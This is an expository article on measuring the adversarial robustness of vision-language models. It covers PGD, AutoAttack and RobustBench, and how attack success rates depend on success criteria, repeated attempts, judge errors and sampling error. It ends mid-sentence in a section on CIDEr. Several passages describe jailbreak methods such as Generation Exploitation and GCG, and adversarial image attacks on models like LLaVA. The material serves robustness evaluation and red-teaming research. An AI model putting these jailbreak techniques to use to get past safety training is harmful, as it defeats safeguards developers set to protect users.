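# Measuring the Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models That Answer in Free Text

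## Robust accuracy for classifiers and what changes when the answer is text

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working when somebody alters its input to make it fail. Early research dealt with programs such as spam filters, and much of the later work with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Changes too small for a person to notice can change the category a classifier chooses. Altered pictures also affect vision-language models, such as chat assistants that accept photographs, which take an image and a text prompt and write a text answer.

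Robust accuracy summarises, as a single percentage, how well a classifier withstands attack. Vision-language models have no agreed equivalent, mainly because people can disagree about whether a written answer counts as a failure. Most measures for text are attempts to reproduce the classifier's percentage.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a system produce an erroneous output. Measuring robustness requires a limit on the attacker's changes, since an attacker free to change anything could substitute a different picture. The usual limit caps the change to any single pixel (formally, it bounds the ℓ∞ norm of the change). This cap is called the perturbation budget, ε, and researchers write it as a fraction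 of 255 brightness levels. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 levels. The budget rests on the assumption that a change this small does not alter the picture's true category.

Attacks differ in their goal and in how much access the attacker has to the model. An untargeted attack aims only to make the answer wrong or different, while a targeted attack aims for an answer the attacker has chosen. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on another model they can access, then tries it on the target.

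Robust accuracy depends a good deal on the attacker's access to the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It labelled 46% of test images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

### Robust accuracy and how attacks estimate it

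Let $f$ be the classifier, $x_i$ the test images, $y_i$ their true labels and $\delta$ the change to an image. Robust accuracy is then

$$\text{RA}(f,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The term in brackets equals 1 when the predicted label is the true label and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image contributes 1 only if the model predicts the true label under every allowed change $\delta$. Averaging over the images gives the percentage. When ε is zero, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

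The minimum makes this a worst-case measure, which random testing estimates poorly. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one directly.

Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a network of realistic size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the problem is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore search, most often with projected gradient descent, or PGD:

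1. Start from the original image, usually with a little random noise inside the budget.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label, and the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value. This is the projection.
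5. Repeat, then check whether the label has changed.

One round is $x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran ten rounds on each training image, with a step size of 2/255, and forty rounds in many of their tests.

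If PGD finds a change that makes the classifier mislabel an image, that image is not robust. If PGD finds none, either no such change exists or the search missed it. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the robust ones plus any that a better attack would have broken, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Methods that prove robustness mathematically give lower bounds, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues leave them out of their benchmark because these bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy.

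Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think the upper bound on robust accuracy was tight. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the final loss values clustered closely with no outliers, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their conjecture holds only where the gradients are informative, and later work found many published defences where they were not.

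### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size, which testers have to tune and often tune badly, and to the standard loss function. A classifier produces a raw score for each label and picks the highest, so multiplying all its scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions. But it pushes the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. In one published model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again and give a much more accurate figure for the model's robustness.

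Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that produces a wrong label, and the fourth uses repeated queries instead of gradients. An image counts as robust if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

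RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started later the same year, made AutoAttack the common test. The leaderboard fixes the data and the budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 for ImageNet's larger images), and its maintainers rerun the test. They also accept results from stronger attacks that outsiders design for a particular model, and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

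On the current RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, a network from Bartoldson and colleagues leads with 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. An undefended network with standard training has 94.78% and 0.0%. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and stronger attacks have lowered it for some models in the table. The second-place model reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack lowered the figure to 73.10%. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added transfer attacks from the network it was built on. Transfer attacks can be more effective than white-box attacks if the defence makes the gradients less useful to the attacker. On the CIFAR-100 table, a similar correction lowered one model from 44.78% to 42.25%, putting it just below the leader's 42.66%.

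Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models across four of the leaderboard's tracks, the newest from 2024. Average robust accuracy was 53.44% on CIFAR-10, 32.12% on CIFAR-100 at the same budget, and 46.69% on ImageNet at half that budget. Bunzel names the 75.28% model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, using the AutoAttack column rather than the column for the best known attack. So even here readers have to check which figure a paper is quoting, though the disagreement is only about two percentage points and can be resolved by looking at the table.

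### Why the classifier's number is easy to interpret

Robust accuracy is simple to define and measure for classifiers mainly because classification has four properties. First, the set of possible outputs is finite, so a program can check an output by testing whether it is identical to the true label. Second, each image has one correct label. Third, the classifier is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same image the same label. Fourth, every output is either the true label or an error, so the success rate of the best possible untargeted attack is 100% minus robust accuracy, provided that mistakes on unaltered images also count as attack successes.

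For a classifier, a successful targeted attack is always a successful untargeted one. If the picture shows a dog and the attacker obtains the label "cat", the label is not "dog". AutoAttack relies on this. To find any error, two of its four attacks try nine target labels in turn, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong label.

None of the four properties holds perfectly even for classifiers. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that some papers call an image adversarial whenever the model's label for it changes, whether or not the original label was right. If the model first labelled an image correctly, a later label is wrong exactly when it has changed, so the two definitions differ little in practice.

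The assumption of one correct label can fail when an attack changes what people see in an image. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the CIFAR-10 images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of attacked test images no longer matched their original label to a human viewer. Their human study was small, but the estimate agreed with their scaling curves, which flattened near 90% robust accuracy. If they are right, 100% is the wrong ceiling for this benchmark, because some answers counted as errors are reasonable readings of a changed picture.

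### From a label to a written answer

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that represent its contents. A connector, often a fairly small network, converts those lists into input for the language model. The language model then processes this input together with the prompt and generates the answer one word or word fragment at a time. Different vision-language models often contain the same encoder. For example, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, two open models that appear in many attack studies, both use CLIP. An attacker who has access only to the encoder can still disturb what reaches the language model.

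Most of the input side carries over from classifiers. The pixels, the budget ε, the gradients and the projection step are the same, since gradients can flow back through all three parts to the image. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to one exception, the need for a small budget. A small budget makes sense when the right answer depends on the picture, because replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog changes the right answer instead of fooling the model. A jailbreak makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and the harmful answer is a failure whatever the picture looks like, so this reason for a small budget no longer applies.

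When the output is text, raising the loss, as PGD tries to do, no longer guarantees an error. If a classifier has ten labels and the probability of the true label falls below one in ten, some other label must be more probable, so raising the loss far enough always produces an error. With text, the attacker can raise the loss on one sentence, say "A dog on the grass", until that sentence is almost impossible, but the probability may have moved to "There's a dog lying on a lawn", which is also correct.

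A classifier's labels form a finite set, but a correct free-text answer can be worded in endless ways, and a word-for-word comparison rejects many of them. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) examined answers to questions about images that scored low on the standard matching metric even though at least four of five human raters accepted them. In 34.25% of these cases, the question had several good answers. For example, "balance" and "pushing" are equally good answers to "What are the sticks for?" about a picture of a skier. Other correct answers scored low because they used synonyms or gave more or less detail than the reference.

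Free-text answers can be vague or only partly correct, so the rule of one correct label does not hold for them. In *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "I see a conifer" to a picture of a Norway spruce. The answer is true but less specific than the label, so they propose placing both on a tree of categories and scoring correctness separately from specificity. A caption can also be partly correct, for example when it is right about a dog but wrong about the sofa the dog is lying on.

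How much credit near misses get can change the ranking of models even before any attack. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, a 2026 benchmark of 18 models, compared a count of exact matches with a score that gives credit for near misses. Eleven models kept their rank, but LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna overtook Phi-3.5-Vision despite having fewer exact matches, because its mistakes were closer to the correct answers.

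When a model can refuse, an answer that isn't correct is not necessarily a success for the attacker. "I can't help with this image" is neither a correct nor a false description, and whether it counts as a success depends on the purpose of the attack. It does if the attacker wants to make an assistant useless, but not if the attacker wants it to identify a cat. In a jailbreak test, the refusal is the behaviour that the developers intended. Rando and colleagues point out that a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, so a robustness figure needs to be reported with some measure of usefulness.

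At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. Assistants commonly sample from these probabilities, so the same image and prompt can yield a correct answer on one run and an incorrect one on the next. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from RobustBench partly for this reason, noting that robust accuracy is defined differently for them. A tester can switch sampling off in an open model by always taking the most probable word. Otherwise, an attack succeeds with some probability, and repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

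Finally, both the model's answer and the correct answer depend on the prompt as well as the image. The prompt has a large effect even in plain classification. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tested models on unaltered images in three ways: with the permitted labels listed in the prompt; with the same list, but with off-list answers converted to the nearest label; and with an open question, after which the testers converted the answers to labels.

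| Model | Closed list | Closed list, off-list answers converted | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV | 43.40% | 52.66% | 62.00% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.14% | 64.31% | 59.23% |

InternVL3.5 leads by about 21 points with the closed list and trails by about 3 with the open question. Two attack studies using the same models and pictures would therefore start from different baselines if one used the closed list and the other used the open question.

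In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) attack models by altering about 1% of an image's pixels, along two crossing lines. They compute the change on a CLIP-style encoder, transfer it to other models, and test classification, captioning and question answering on 300 photographs. The CLIP encoder's accuracy in classifying images into 80 named categories fell from 93% to 40.67%. For LLaVA-1.5, they used GPT-4 as a judge because, they argue, word matching often misses changes in meaning. The consistency score for its captions fell from 78.60% to 46.40%, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 68% to 47.45%.

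The same attack method therefore lowers the score by about 52, 32 or 21 points depending on the task, even before considering any errors by the judge. Scores before the attack also differ. Nearly a third of LLaVA-1.5's answers counted as wrong without any attack, so the score after an attack is of little use without the score before it.

Even the ranking of attacks depends on the task. On LLaVA-1.6, the attack by Hu and colleagues damaged captions more than a rival attack that alters the scene's lighting, leaving 44.20% consistency compared with 61.60%. The lighting attack did more damage to question answering, leaving 43% of answers correct compared with 48.87%.

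### One photograph, five answers

An invented example illustrates most of these difficulties. A photograph shows a golden retriever, and the prompt is "What is in this picture?" The clean answer, which the model gives for the unaltered image, is "A golden retriever lying on grass." An attacker who wants the answer "a cat" makes five attempts within the same budget and gets five different answers. The table shows how each answer scores under three success criteria.

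| Answer after the attack | Wording differs from the clean answer | Says something false about the photo | Says the animal is a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A retriever with a golden coat, resting on a lawn." (paraphrase) | success | no | no |
| "An animal outdoors." (vaguer) | success | no | no |
| "A poodle lying on grass." (wrong breed) | success | success | no |
| "I can't help with this image." (refusal) | success | no | no |
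| "A cat lying on grass." (target) | success | success | success |
| **Attack success rate** | **100%** | **40%** | **20%** |

Every column uses the same model, photo and answers. The first criterion is too generous because it counts a paraphrase that no user would complain about. With sampling on, it would also count many answers to the unaltered photo. The third is strict but suits an attacker who needs the answer to mention the cat.

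The middle criterion is the hardest to settle. Under it, the refusal counts as harmless, although the user has learned nothing about the picture. If an attack instead succeeded whenever the answer failed to convey that the photo shows a dog, the vague answer and the refusal would count and the poodle no longer would, for a rate of 60%. Both rules are fair readings of "the attack made the answer wrong", but they give different results for three of the five answers.

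This choice does not arise with a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has labels for "dog" and "cat" but none for "poodle" or "animal", and which cannot refuse. When the answer is text, a targeted success also may not be an untargeted one. If a program applies the third criterion by searching for the word "cat", it counts "A dog, not a cat" as a success for the attacker, even though the answer is correct.

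## Theory of what an attack success rate measures

The five answers about the golden retriever gave a success rate of 100%, 40% or 20%, depending on the success criterion. The rate also depends on choices such as which goals the attacker pursues, how many attempts each goal gets and who judges the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for deciding when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. The framework was built for jailbreaks of models that take text prompts, but much of it applies to altered images too.

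### Estimand and estimate

The framework borrows the statistical distinction between an estimate, which is the number an experiment produces, and an estimand, which is the unknown quantity the experimenter wants to learn. In a drug trial, the estimate might be the share of participants who survive three years. The estimand would then be the chance of surviving three years among all the patients the drug is meant for. It would be a mistake to compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, however large the trials, because the estimands differ. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often make this kind of mistake.

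Three components, which together they call a threat model, go into the estimand for an attack:

- the success criterion $s$, which says which answers count as successes;
- the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the population of goals that the test goals are supposed to represent (in a jailbreak test, a goal is a harmful request);
- the conditions $\mathcal{C}$, meaning what the attacker knows, can change and can afford.

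For an attack that makes one attempt per goal, the estimand is

$$\alpha=\Pr_{g\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(R_g)=1\big]$$

where $R_g$ is the model's answer when the attacker pursues goal $g$ under the conditions $\mathcal{C}$. An experiment estimates $\alpha$ by trying $n$ goals and reporting the share that a judge $J$ counts as achieved. The judge stands in for $s$, which nobody can apply perfectly at scale.

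Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing for the intended claim. Measurement validity means that each experiment measures its estimand accurately, so the test goals must represent $\mathcal{D}$ and the judge must agree with $s$. Together the two requirements are sufficient, but a precise definition can still be a bad one. For example, a criterion that counted every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a success would be easy to apply but would not measure safety.

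Unsuitable test goals can make a measurement invalid on their own. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests, each meant to break a provider's usage policy, and reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category of political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with OpenAI's policy. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. Several requests only asked whether the model was able to do something. A model that answers such questions raises the attack success rate without doing anything its developer prohibits.

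### Combining several attempts at one goal

Papers usually report attack success rate as the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed. When each goal gets several attempts, researchers must combine the outcomes into one verdict for that goal, and their choice of rule changes the quantity they are estimating.

The most common rule counts a goal as achieved if at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and

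$$\Pr[\text{at least one success in }K]=1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, the result is $1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$. An attack that works one time in a hundred therefore scores 98%.

Some researchers use the opposite rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak prompt only if it keeps working when rerun, so the reported rate falls as the number of repeats rises. If all $K$ runs must succeed, the probability that a prompt counts is $p^K$. The table compares the rules for a weak attack and a strong one.

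| Aggregation rule | Each attempt succeeds 1% of the time | Each attempt succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1% | 90% |
| At least one of 10 | 9.6% | almost 100% |
| At least one of 392 | 98% | almost 100% |
| All 10 | almost 0% | 35% |

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-analysed. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its words. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG.

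Generation Exploitation drew 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request and then produced a single answer. So Generation Exploitation's 89% success rate estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while GCG's 31% estimates how often a single answer does. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it produces during its 500 steps.

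They also reran the experiment, drawing 49 answers per request under each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make improbable words more likely). The rate of at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had succeeded often did so less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average success rate barely changed, but even a small chance per answer makes at least one success in 49 much more likely. The 7B model fits this explanation less well, because its single-answer rate also rose with temperature.

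If repeated sampling has such a large effect, an attack needs to succeed more often than repeated sampling of the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single answer to the plain requests, 88% for their best jailbreak with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most of their other jailbreaks.

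The 83% deserves some caution because the judge was not the one Chu and colleagues used, and a temperature of 2.0 can produce rambling text that a judge may mistake for compliance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) resampled plain requests 100 times at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8 and measured success rates of 100% with keyword matching but 50% with a stricter judge model. Even 50% is a high baseline, and they recommend giving the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack.

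### Goals of unequal difficulty

The formula $1-(1-p)^K$ applies to one goal at a time. Using the average success probability of many goals as $p$ generally overestimates the success rate. Suppose half the goals are impossible and each of the others succeeds on 2% of attempts. The average is 1%, as before, but after 392 attempts per goal the attacker has achieved almost all of the possible goals, so the success rate is about 50%, rather than the 98% the formula gives.

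For a single goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Because real goals vary in difficulty, the average of this chance over goals shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this slower decline to the many goals whose success probability is close to zero.

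In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to model how difficulty varies across goals. In their model, when the number of attempts $N$ is large, the share of goals not yet achieved is roughly proportional to $N^{-a}$, where a smaller $a$ means that more goals are nearly impossible. With $a=0.4$, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the remaining goals unachieved. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

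The ranking of two attacks can therefore change as the number of attempts $K$ grows. In a test by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the request did worse than ADV-LLM with one attempt per goal, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Which of the two is stronger depends on $K$, and readers can't see this in a paper that reports results for only one value of $K$.

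Readers can convert between values of $K$ if the researchers publish the outcome of every attempt. If a goal had $k$ successes in $M$ stored attempts, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) sets out. One success in 100 attempts, for example, gives a 10% chance for a selection of ten. Averaging this over the goals gives the success rate for $N$ attempts without assuming that all goals are equally hard. Most papers publish only the final percentage, which doesn't allow the conversion.

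### Errors made by the judge

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A judged success is either a real success that the judge recognised, which happens with probability $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, or a failure that it misread, which happens with probability $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. The expected attack success rate is the sum:

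$$r=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

An attack that never works still scores FPR on average, and one that always works scores only TPR.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to two hypothetical systems, A and B. Attacks succeed half the time on both, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's answers, but the expected attack success rate is 46% for A and 60% for B. The judge's error rates on each system can be calculated from these numbers, because a true rate of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.8 mean that TPR − FPR = 0.6, and the judged rate is half of TPR + FPR.

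| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more successes on A and counts more failed attacks as successes on B, so B looks 14 points more vulnerable although the systems are equally vulnerable. This can happen even when the same judge scores both systems with equal accuracy. Judges' error rates also differ between systems in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely that two judges often misclassified as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

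Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5, and for B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, using an example judge with the same error rates as B. Such a judge's raw score is too high for attacks whose true success rate is below 75% and too low for attacks whose true rate is above it.

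The inversion is unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because the judge's verdict then hardly depends on the answer. If they are equal, the formula divides by zero. Otherwise, dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies errors in the inputs. A one-point error in the judged rate becomes a 1.7-point error in the corrected rate when the difference is 0.6, and a 10-point error when it is 0.1.

Researchers also have to estimate the judge's error rates, usually from a sample of answers labeled by people, and this adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge scores 100 answers from B, and its error rates are estimated from another 100 answers that people labeled as successes and 100 they labeled as failures. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use then gives a 95% interval of about 32% to 68% around the corrected 50%. With a perfect judge, the interval would be about 40% to 60%. With a judge that has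 a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, it would run from 0% to 100%. Estimates can also fall outside that range, for example when the judged rate is below the estimated FPR, and Lee and colleagues then cut the interval off at 0% or 100%.

An approach that takes less work is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of good and bad answers changes, if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is really a success. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. In a comparison of two models on multiple-subject exam questions, applying the judge's error rates for one model to both led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

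Applying System A's error rates to System B gives B a corrected success rate of (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, so the false gap between them grows from 14 points to 23. Fiedler proposes comparing TPR − FPR across models before sharing error rates, as a necessary but not sufficient check. Here the difference is 0.6 for both systems, so the check would miss the problem, and testers have to compare TPR and FPR separately.

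Judge errors also build up over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers. If its mistakes are independent, an attack that never works will appear to achieve 39.5% of goals with 50 attempts at each. With 392 attempts, the figure would be 98%. A judge that correctly rejects 99% of failed answers can therefore be useless for a best-of-392 score. Researchers who use such a score need to check the judge's final verdict for each goal, including any step that selects the most promising answer.

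### Precision, recall and the judged rate

Papers that test a judge often report its precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of its "success" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real successes it finds, which is the same as TPR. Both describe the same group of answers, the real successes that the judge recognised. As a share of all answers, this group is the true rate times recall, and it is also the judged rate times precision. Setting the two equal gives

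$$\text{judged rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For B, recall is 90% and precision is 0.45/0.60 = 75%, so the judged rate is 50% × 0.90/0.75 = 60%. For A, recall is 76% and precision is about 83%, so the judged rate is 46%.

If the judge's precision and recall are equal, its false alarms and missed successes cancel out and the judged rate is right. This holds even if precision and recall are both 50%, so that half the "success" verdicts are wrong. A judged rate that matches the human one is therefore weak evidence that the judge labels individual answers accurately.

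Precision measured on one attack may not hold for another, because it depends on how often the attack works. B's judge has a precision of 75% when half the attacks succeed. With a true rate of 5%, the same TPR and FPR give a judged rate of 33%, and precision drops to about 14%. If researchers have people check only the answers the judge counted as successes, they learn the precision but not the recall. The judged rate times precision is then a lower bound on the true rate, since it leaves out the successes the judge missed.

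### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a test on 100 images only estimates the rate for the population they come from. Suppose an attack succeeds on 95 of them. The usual standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{100}}\approx0.022$$

and 1.96 standard errors either side of 95% gives an interval of 90.7% to 99.3%. This calculation relies on a normal approximation that works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that such 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If all 100 attacks succeed, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the attack could never fail.

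Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for this kind of data. For 100 successes in 100 images, the Wilson interval is 96.3% to 100%. For 95 successes, it is 88.8% to 97.8%, and the more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval is 88.7% to 98.4%. A reported 95% is therefore compatible with a true rate of 89%, and a rival attack that scored 92% may well be just as good. If both attacks ran on the same images, testers can compare their outcomes image by image, which is usually more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

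These intervals treat every image as an independent draw, which is often untrue in attack studies. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL with three methods at five budgets and produced 7,035 altered images, which works out to 469 pairs of source and target pictures, each used 15 times. The study also asked four questions about each altered image, and an image that fools the model on one question may be more likely to fool it on another. Treating all these answers as independent would make the interval much too narrow.

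Intervals of this kind don't account for a biased judge, unsuitable goals or a mismatched aggregation rule. If any of these problems is present, using more images would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Applying the framework to altered images

Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks that require access to a model's weights, saying that these need a different setup. White-box attacks on images require that access, so their framework doesn't automatically apply to them.

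The formulas for judge error and sampling error are the same whether the attacker changes words or pixels. They require only a yes-or-no verdict from the judge and a true answer to whether the attack succeeded.

The success criterion for a text jailbreak takes the harmful request and the answer, but for an altered image it may also need the original image, the model's answer to that image (the clean answer) or the attacker's target. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses a judge model to check whether the new description fits the target image in a targeted attack, and whether it differs in meaning from the description of the original in an untargeted one. *VisInject* (2026) has its judge compare the answers to the clean and altered images, and score separately how much the answer changed and whether the target appeared in it. If the criterion refers to the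 clean answer, the estimand depends on how the model behaves without an attack, so two models can differ in attack success rate partly because their clean answers differ.

A goal likewise becomes a picture, a question and, for a targeted attack, a target. Getting a model to call a dog a wolf is presumably easier than getting it to call a dog an airliner. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* pairs its images at random, so most targets are unrelated to the original picture. A study that picked similar pairs would sample from a different distribution of goals.

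The conditions have to include the attacker's access to the model and the perturbation budget, which has no close counterpart in text jailbreaks. Success rates at budgets of 4/255 and 16/255 estimate different quantities, much as two-year and three-year survival rates do.

The formula for repeated attempts carries over least well, because it assumes that the attempts are independent. Forty rounds of PGD are steps in a single search, each starting where the last one stopped, so a tester who checks only the final image has made one attempt. A tester who checks the answer after every round and stops at the first success counts the attack as successful if any of the 40 rounds succeeds, but can't use $1-(1-p)^{40}$ to predict the result.

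Resampling also has no effect if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. In that case $p$ is either 0 or 1 for each altered image, and $1-(1-p)^K$ equals $p$ for every $K$. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes an experiment of this kind, in which a hundred attempts were nearly identical because the prompt was fixed and sampling was switched off. It suggests checking for this by dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of attempts. For images, variety can come from new random starting points, different source models or different questions.

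Robust accuracy and AutoAttack both count an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds. This rule is natural for adversarial images and suits questions about a determined attacker, who needs only one altered image that works. The success rate of a single attempt is a better guide to what happens when a user meets one such image by chance. Both are legitimate estimands, but the comparison of 89% with 31% was a mistake because it set one against the other.

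Testers can also run an equivalent of the plain-request baseline by asking about the unaltered picture as many times as the attack asks about the altered one, then repeating this with random noise of the same size as the attack's alteration. This baseline may be high if success means only that the answer changed. If success means that a dog photo yields a particular false sentence chosen by the attacker, the baseline will usually be near zero, which makes a high attack success rate easier to attribute to the attack.

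### Showing that a failure exists

None of this matters much if the aim is only to find out whether a failure is possible. Red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often has that aim, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their requirements. A single altered photograph that reliably makes an assistant describe a stop sign as a speed limit sign proves that the weakness exists. This proof needs no goal distribution, aggregation rule or confidence interval, though someone still has to check that the answer is wrong.

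Failed attacks don't prove that a model is robust. If an attack fails on all 100 test images, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate still extends to 3.7%, and a stronger attack might succeed on many of the same images.

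## White-box experiments scored against reference answers

The measurements closest to robust accuracy come from white-box experiments on captioning and visual question answering. Researchers compare the attacked model's answers with human-written answers for the same images. For untargeted attacks, they usually set no success criterion and instead report the average score before and after the attack, so the value of the result depends on how well the score measures answer quality.

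### How CIDEr and VQA accuracy work

The usual score for captions is CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe the picture. A program splits the caption and each human caption (the references) into sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then gives sequence $k$ in sentence $s$ the weight

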